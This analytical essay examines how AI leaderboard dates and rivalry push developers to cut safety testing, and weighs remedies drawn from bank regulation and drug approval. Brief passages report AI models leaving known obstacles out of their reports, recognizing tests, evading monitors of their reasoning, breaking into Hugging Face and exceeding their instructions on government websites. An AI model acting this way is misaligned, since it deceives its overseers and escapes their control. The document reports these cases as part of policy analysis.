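OpenAI continued to launch cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Since OpenAI had planned to release the earlier model in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better flagship. Even the shorter wait is about a third of the typical seven-week lead.

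It is unclear how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This fault resembles one of the two problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. It may be milder, but OpenAI gave too little information in September for outsiders to compare the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

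OpenAI seems to have changed the new model shortly before launch. Early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). Any external evaluators working with the same early version would have missed those changes too.

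OpenAI's launch came eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and one day before Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It was 13 days before the November 30 reading of Arena, in the period when launches rushed to meet that date would occur. Because the two rival launches were so close, the timing does little to show what OpenAI was responding to.

### Earlier delays

OpenAI had previously postponed a release to run more tests. In July 2025, it planned to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A week before the planned launch, Sam Altman said the company needed more time to review "high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI could not recall the weights after publishing them, so any flaw it missed would remain in the downloaded copies. It released two open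 models on August 5, about three weeks late.

The delay cost OpenAI little revenue because the models were free to download, but it did reduce the attention they received. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, on July 11, the day Altman announced the delay. The delay also pushed the release past August 2, so OpenAI lost the two-year grace period it would have had for those models under the European Union's AI Act.

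Kimi K2 could also have given OpenAI a commercial reason to wait and improve its own model. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders cannot check a company's stated reason for a delay if the company publishes neither the original test results nor the new ones.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos for longer. On April 7, 2026, it revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

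Most customers therefore waited about two months. Anthropic's revenue still grew faster in that quarter than in the next, so the restriction did no obvious financial damage, though the company might have earned more without it. Withholding a model also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic made its announcement a week after a quarter ended, so it had almost three months to make up any lost sales before the new quarter closed.

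OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in the model and would slow its development until suitable safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company knows how long the delay lasted.

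On September 1 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and within hours OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI ended the delay and launched Astra two days later. It may simply have finished its safeguards that week, but a company can delay a model for sound reasons and still let a competitor influence when the delay ends.

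### Pauses in training

OpenAI has also paused training, which affects later models more than the one about to launch. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them by attacking them, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

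OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The lost research time may have cost far more, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

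OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future. The second pause came within a week of the end of the quarter, but it did little harm to OpenAI's rank or sales at that date because the models in training were not yet on sale.

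The August pause is more telling because OpenAI slowed down even though Anthropic did not join it. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that it need not pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

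Competition for staff may have helped bring about the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A company that needs these researchers to build its next model has a commercial reason to listen to them. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted.

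### Requests from the US government

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before releasing it more widely. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this limited preview.

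Altman told them on June 24, six days before the end of the quarter and the monthly reading of Arena. OpenAI accepted the restriction even though releasing only to a short list of approved customers would bring in fewer sales by June 30 than a general launch.

According to Axios, Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos had already drawn the administration into this role. By August both companies faced a voluntary federal review before release, but the government had not published the details, and companies did not know how long a review would take. That uncertainty makes it harder to plan a launch for a particular date. A review of every leading developer would also disadvantage each one less than a request to a single developer, because none would fall behind an unreviewed rival.

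The government's support for delay is limited. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay there.

### Ranked but not yet available

A staged release lets a developer enter some rankings before the public can use its model. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index while it was open only to selected users, so Google could get the publicity without giving everyone access to a model that might help attackers.

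Suppose a model needs 30 days of testing, and training ends 20 days before a snapshot date. If the ranking counts only public models, the developer must cut ten days of testing or miss the date. If it also counts restricted models, the developer can give the ranking's operator and selected users access on day 20, then finish testing before releasing the model publicly on day 30. The selected users face more risk than they would have ten days later, but they are few enough for the developer to watch closely.

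Not every leaderboard lets a developer get an early score for a model and then keep it restricted for months. Arena allows two weeks between an early score and full release, so a developer that wanted to keep a model restricted for two months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could not meet the limit.

An early ranking also has less commercial value when the model is restricted. The model can impress journalists and investors, but it earns little until ordinary customers can buy it, so the developer still has a reason to hurry the public launch. A rival can also lose first place to a model that most customers cannot use. Carbon's entry pushed Opus 5.5 off the top of the index, for example, and a developer in Anthropic's position might respond by speeding up its own public release. Staged release can therefore ease the pressure of a ranking date on one developer while increasing competitive pressure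 on another.

### Allowances for what rivals do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both take rivals' behaviour into account. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have increased the danger, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release. It must also announce the change, judge that it adds little risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

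The last condition matters most. If two developers both follow this rule, they cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the one that lowers its safeguards must keep them stronger than the other's. But one careless competitor could allow both to drop to just above its own level. The rule also relies on OpenAI to judge its own risks and a rival's when it has money at stake.

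Some critics already doubted OpenAI's motives. The same framework also gave less weight to the risk of AI persuading people. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this change raised the question of whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. The company argued that if one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, the world could become less safe.

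Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the developer that pauses is more careful than its rivals and those rivals would not pause too. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will pause. The argument also applies better to a long pause than to a short one, since rivals gain little from a two-week head start.

Both companies have still shown some restraint since these changes. Anthropic withheld Mythos two months after giving up its promise to pause, and OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 while its main rival carried on. However, withholding a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training, and the policies would face a harder test if a rival released an equally dangerous model first.

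Both policies concern what competitors do, whatever the date, so removing every fixed ranking date would not change OpenAI's allowance or Anthropic's argument.

### The staff statement of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which is another example of the prisoner's dilemma.

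The statement is unusually direct testimony, because many of the signatories build these models and some put their names to much stronger warnings. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared a rapid acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the statement suits managers as well as staff because a company that says it cannot slow down alone has an excuse for not trying.

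Within weeks, OpenAI did slow down alone. This is consistent with the signatories' statement if they meant a lasting slowdown. A company can pause for two weeks or skip one model without losing its place in the industry, but it could lose customers and investors if it skipped several in a row. Axios also noted that many American companies and officials feared losing the lead to China, which a pause by every American laboratory would not prevent.

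After the August pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered a more modest standard for pacing, in which laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than all waiting for a fixed period. By that standard, a laboratory can make some progress alone, and the length of a delay matters less than what testing remained.

### Delays and rushes nobody hears about

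The public learns about some delays more easily than others. OpenAI had to explain why it was delaying its open model because people were expecting it the following week. The Wall Street Journal revealed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra before the company confirmed it. But a developer that hasn't announced a date can postpone a launch by a month without outsiders noticing.

Developers also have reasons to publicize some delays. When politicians are worried about AI, a company that holds back a model can show that it takes the danger seriously. It may also be tempted to blame safety for a delay caused by disappointing performance or a shortage of computing power.

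Rushed launches are at least as hard to detect, because developers do not announce that they skipped tests. Outsiders usually find out only if an employee or an external evaluator reveals it.

Publicly known cases are an unreliable measure of how often developers delay launches for safety rather than rush them, because nobody knows which kind of case is more likely to become public. Suppose developers delay 20 launches for safety and rush another 20. If the public hears about half of the delays but only a tenth of the rushed launches, it will know of ten delays and two rushed launches, and developers will seem to choose caution five times out of six. If those proportions are reversed, developers will seem to put competition first just as often.

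Most documented delays come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about their safety decisions than some competitors do. Meta and xAI may have held back models just as often without saying so, or may never have held one back.

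## Rules that make the date matter less

Outsiders may never learn how often developers rush a launch to meet a ranking date, but the people who read rankings can give developers less reason to rush. Bank supervisors have worked on this problem longest, because they found that banks reduce their size at year-end to lower the scores that help determine how much capital they must hold.

### Averaging over a period

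In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on their averages over the year. Three of the thirteen figures in a bank's score, such as payments, already cover a year's activity. The other ten, such as derivatives, are amounts on the last day of the year and would become averages. The Committee favored averaging daily values, which it expected to remove the incentive for window dressing, but it also considered month-end and quarter-end values.

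A bank's score depends partly on the other banks' figures, so a bank that shrinks for a day raises the scores of banks that don't. Similarly, a developer that moves up an AI ranking by cutting its testing pushes a more careful developer down.

The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on October 16, 2026. The US Federal Reserve proposed averaging some figures that it now reads on a single date each year, and was due to vote on final rules on December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). It is too early to know what these changes will do, but banks that already had to report daily averages of their borrowing withdrew less from the repo market at quarter-end than banks that could report only the last day's figure.

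GFMA, IIF and ISDA's *Consultation response* sets out three financial trade groups' objections to daily or monthly averages. Banks collect and check this information every quarter, so they would have to rebuild their systems and might have to rely on approximations that they could not check as well. The groups asked for an average of four quarter-end values instead. That would make window dressing more expensive, since a bank would have to shrink four times a year to get the full benefit, but it would not end the practice.

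The groups also argued that a bank can hardly influence its score, because it would have to shrink by €51 billion to lose one point. By their own figures, however, a bank also loses a point if it cuts its derivatives by €916 billion. Researchers had estimated that 15 banks near a threshold cut their derivatives by a combined €30 trillion or so at year-end because of the rule. That would lower each bank's score by about two points on average, enough to move a bank that is just over a threshold into the band below.

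In the US, SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* objects that daily averages would overstate banks' derivatives, because offsetting contracts build up between the regular rounds in which banks cancel them. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* notes that the Basel changes could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce how much business banks can take on.

An AI ranking would avoid most of these drawbacks. Arena updates its scores continually, so a newspaper or a prediction market could save the scores each day and average them.

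In the earlier example, a developer could win a $25 million prize by launching ten days early, and the lost testing cost it $8.7 million. Suppose the prize is instead divided according to how many readings each model leads in a 90-day period.

| How the ranking is read | Most that a launch ten days earlier can gain |
|---|---|
| Once, on the last day | $25 million |
| At three month-ends | $8.3 million |
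| On each of the 90 days | $2.8 million |

Only the single reading makes the cut worthwhile, though the month-end average comes close.

The result is less clear if the whole prize goes to the developer with the highest average score. Suppose a developer's old model scores 1500 points and its new one 1520, while a rival's model stays at 1510. The developer wins if its new model is on the leaderboard for more than 45 of the 90 days. If it had planned to launch 40 days before the end, launching ten days earlier would win the whole $25 million. But a developer can seldom work out the decisive day in advance, because it depends on what rivals release later. If every day is equally likely to be decisive, launching ten days earlier adds a one-in-nine chance of winning the prize, which is again worth $2.8 million.

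Averaging also leaves a small reward for speed on every day of the year, about $280,000 a day in this example. A developer that had settled on 30 days of testing, after weighing the risk of a flaw against the cost of delay, would now do best to test for 23 days, and it would make that cut for every launch. If the same $25 million were spread over a year, the developer would test for 28 days.

A partial reform can also move the problem elsewhere. The Basel Committee warned that if only some figures became daily averages, banks might window dress the others. When regulators began to look for pumping at quarter-ends, some fund managers moved it to other months. If a prediction market averaged Arena's text scores but still used the image leaderboard from a single day, developers of image models would face the same date as before.

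### Reading the ranking on an unannounced day

The reader of a ranking could check it on one random day instead of averaging over all the days. If each of 90 days is equally likely, launching a model ten days earlier raises the chance that it is in the ranking on the chosen day by about 11 percentage points. The expected gain from the earlier launch is $2.8 million, the same as with daily averages.

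A single reading on a random day is useful when each reading takes a lot of work, for example when experts have to grade companies by hand. But one day's result depends more on luck than an average does. If models are closely matched, a random reading could give first place to one that led for only a few days.

Somebody who knows the day in advance could also leak it or bet on it. The easiest protection is to choose the day at random once the period has ended, then look up the scores for that day, so nobody can know it while developers are still choosing launch dates. This works for Arena because its past scores can be saved, but not for a test that somebody has to run on the day.

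A randomly drawn ranking date also has to come from a long period. If it always falls in the last week of a quarter, a developer can make sure its model is on the leaderboard when that week begins, so the only change is that the deadline comes a week earlier. No major AI ranking seems to have tried random dates, so nobody knows whether journalists and customers would give the results as much attention.

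### Separate categories for models not yet on sale

MLPerf, the benchmark for AI hardware, has three categories. Customers can already buy or rent "available" systems, and "preview" systems are due to go on sale soon. The third is for research prototypes and machines that a company built for its own use. A company that enters a preview system promises to enter it again as an available one, normally in the next round. If it doesn't, or if the system turns out to be slower, the organizers mark the earlier result as invalid.

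An AI ranking could likewise list restricted models separately. A developer could still meet a snapshot date with a restricted model instead of rushing its public release, but that model would not push a public one out of first place, so rivals would have less reason to hurry in response.

Two of MLPerf's rules would need to change. A late chip harms nobody, but a fixed time limit for moving an AI model out of the preview category would pressure its developer to release it. Arena's two-week limit between an early score and full release already does this. The rule against slower systems also suits AI models poorly, because a developer that adds safeguards during testing may end up with a model that refuses more requests and wins fewer votes. The developer should be able to replace the old score with a lower one without penalty.

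This remedy would fail if the press treated first place among previews as the result that mattered most. Developers would then rush to enter unfinished models, although selected users would face most of the risk.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can have good reasons to keep a model restricted after its tests are complete. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that can find security flaws in software, which helps both the companies that fix flaws and the criminals who exploit them. The developer decides how many weeks those companies will have the model before everyone else.

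Each side can attempt one step per week. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which all users take about nine more weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a released patch. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues use weekly probabilities of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. An attacker who has only the older Claude Opus 4.6 finds a flaw with probability 0.22 and builds an exploit with probability 0.14. The average times are therefore:

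- Attacker with Mythos: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7 weeks
- Defender with Mythos: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10 weeks
- Attacker with Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 12 weeks

When both sides get Mythos at once, the attacker is typically ready three weeks before the patch, but the patch typically comes first if only the defender has it.

When attackers and defenders both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defenders' losses hardly changed. The best head start for defenders with Mythos was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release did. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with different probabilities for four pairs of successive models, and some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of cases. The best length is much less certain, and for Mythos it fell to 12 weeks when there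 was one flaw to fix instead of two.

The probabilities are rough. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They also had to assume how much the developer loses from each week of delay. In their game, each side can see the other's progress, which makes the defender look more effective than it would be in reality. The attacker cares only about doing damage, which probably makes attacks more frequent than they would be in reality. The game covers a single release, and no attacker gets the model early.

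For AI rankings, the most important assumption is that there are no rival developers. Twenty-four weeks is more than three times as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead, so a competitor would probably release something similar before the head start ended. Attackers could then use that model, and the developer would have little reason to keep its own model restricted. Still, the direction of the result supports listing restricted models in some form, because a ranking that counts only public models rewards a developer for ending the head start early.

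### Ranking only models with a system card

A ranking's operator could refuse to list a model until its developer has published a system card. This rule would have kept Gemini 2.5 Pro off Arena for about three weeks and GPT-4.1 off it altogether.

The rule is easy to apply, but it rewards publishing a card more than testing the model. A developer short of time could publish a card with little detail, or move staff from testing to writing. Even if the operator also required the date of each test, it would still have to decide how to treat incomplete cards.

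Operators also have a reason to be lenient. People visit leaderboards to see the newest models, so an operator that leaves out a popular one may lose visitors to a competitor with no such rule. The condition would be easier to maintain if several rankings adopted it together, or if the law already required the document.

### What the law requires before a release

California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified "frontier" model, according to the National Law Review. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A system card can serve as the report, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). All developers of these models must state the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize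 their assessments of catastrophic risk and give the results.

Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that the duty begins when a developer makes the model available to a third party. A developer therefore can't put off the report by calling a release experimental or by opening the model to selected customers first.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a very similar duty from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Developers have little reason to rush launches into December to beat the start date, because California already requires them to publish a report.

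Developers that signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice agreed to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most powerful models before putting it on the market.

These laws make it harder to launch a model first and publish the card weeks later. But the two state laws let developers publish the report alongside the model, which leaves outsiders no time to read it and object before release. Neither state sets a minimum testing time, so a developer could comply by honestly reporting one week of tests. Both laws also exclude capable models that needed less computing power to train, however dangerous they are.

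### A minimum testing period

A more direct rule would require a certain number of days between giving evaluators the final model and releasing or ranking it. The EU's code of practice comes closest to such a rule, since it treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Suppose a ranking accepts only models with at least 20 days of testing. Without the rule, the single developer in the example was willing to cut its testing from 30 days to about nine for a $25 million prize, leaving a 12.8% chance of a serious flaw. With the rule, it can cut testing only to 20 days, which leaves a 7.4% chance. If the minimum is 30 days, a developer that finishes training too late to complete them has to miss the date.

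The minimum testing period can create its own deadline. If a model has to launch on June 22 to be ranked on June 30, evaluators must have the final version by about May 25 to get their 20 business days. The rush then happens in May, when the developer is still training the model and running its own tests. The developer may hand over a version that isn't ready to start the 20 days on time.

The rules must also cover changes that the developer makes to the model during those 20 days. Restarting the period after every change would give developers a reason to leave flaws unfixed, but if it never restarts, evaluators may spend most of it testing a model that the public will never use. A reasonable compromise would restart the period after further training meant to make the model more capable, but let developers add safeguards without a restart and have the evaluators check only those.

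Developers may also treat the minimum as a target. A developer that would have tested a risky model for 40 days can stop at 20 and say it met the standard. The days also have to be useful, and many of METR's days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were not. The minimum period should therefore start when evaluators have the final version and working access to it.

OpenAI signed the code but later gave two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, less time than the code's figure. OpenAI may still have met the standard through its own longer tests. A rule meant to protect outside testing would have to count outside testers' days separately from the company's own.

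### Spreading out launches and checking them again

Cohen, Gurun and Li found more adverse effects among drugs approved in December. In a Cato Institute research brief, they outline two remedies. One would require regulators to spread approvals more evenly over time. The other is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods would wait for a second review before final approval. Both are proposals, so there is no record of how well they work.

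Monthly quotas could spread approvals over the year, but regulators might then hurry to fill each month's quota. The same researchers also found a surge at month-ends, so monthly quotas could replace one rush with twelve smaller ones.

Spreading out AI launches is even harder because nobody assigns launch dates. A ranking's operator could limit how many models it adds each week, but developers would then hurry to claim one of those slots.

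A more practical option is for external evaluators to retest any model launched in the two weeks before a snapshot date. The operator could mark the model's rank as provisional until they finished. For a yearly ranking, this would focus scarce evaluators on about one launch in 25. It would save little effort with monthly readings, because 49 of the 93 launches counted earlier came in the two weeks before the last day of a month.

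The threat of losing the rank would not deter many developers. Cutting ten days of testing raises the chance of a serious flaw by 2.9 percentage points. Even if the second review found every flaw, the risk of losing a $25 million prize would add only about $0.7 million to the cost of the cut. The review would help mainly by finding flaws sooner. It would find a flaw in a drug in the holding tank before any patient took the drug, but a public AI model would already be in use. The developer would have to keep the model restricted until the review was complete to get the same protection.

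### Which remedies also slow a race

Averaging a ranking or hiding the date of a reading does not remove the incentive to cut testing when customers are reacting to a rival's product. Suppose there is no ranking date, but a rival has just launched a better model and the developer loses $1 million in sales each day until it responds. Cutting ten days of testing saves the developer $10 million and costs it $8.7 million.

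A minimum testing period can help, depending on who imposes it. A ranking's operator can only refuse to list a model that hasn't met the minimum. If the rank is worth $1 million to a developer and launching early is worth $1.3 million, after subtracting the cost of cutting testing short, the developer will launch early and give up the rank. A legal minimum would prohibit the early launch.

| Remedy | Pressure from a snapshot date | Pressure from a rival's launch |
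|---|---|---|
| Averaging, or a random day from a long period | Much lower | Unchanged |
| Separate category for restricted models | Lower, if a preview result satisfies the press | Slightly lower, since the developer can respond without a public launch |
| System card as a condition of entry | Slightly lower | Unchanged for a developer willing to go unranked |
| Minimum testing period set by a ranking | Much lower | Lower only if the rank is worth more than the early launch |
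| Minimum testing period set by law | Much lower | Much lower among developers that the law covers |
| Second review of hurried models | Slightly lower | Unchanged, unless the review covers every hurried launch |

Developers themselves could gain from a legal minimum. In the earlier example with two developers and one prize, a rule requiring both to take at least 30 days would leave each $8.7 million better off than if both cut to 20, and neither would have to trust the other. The rule would be worth less to them if a third developer, in a country without it, could launch after 20 days and take the prize.
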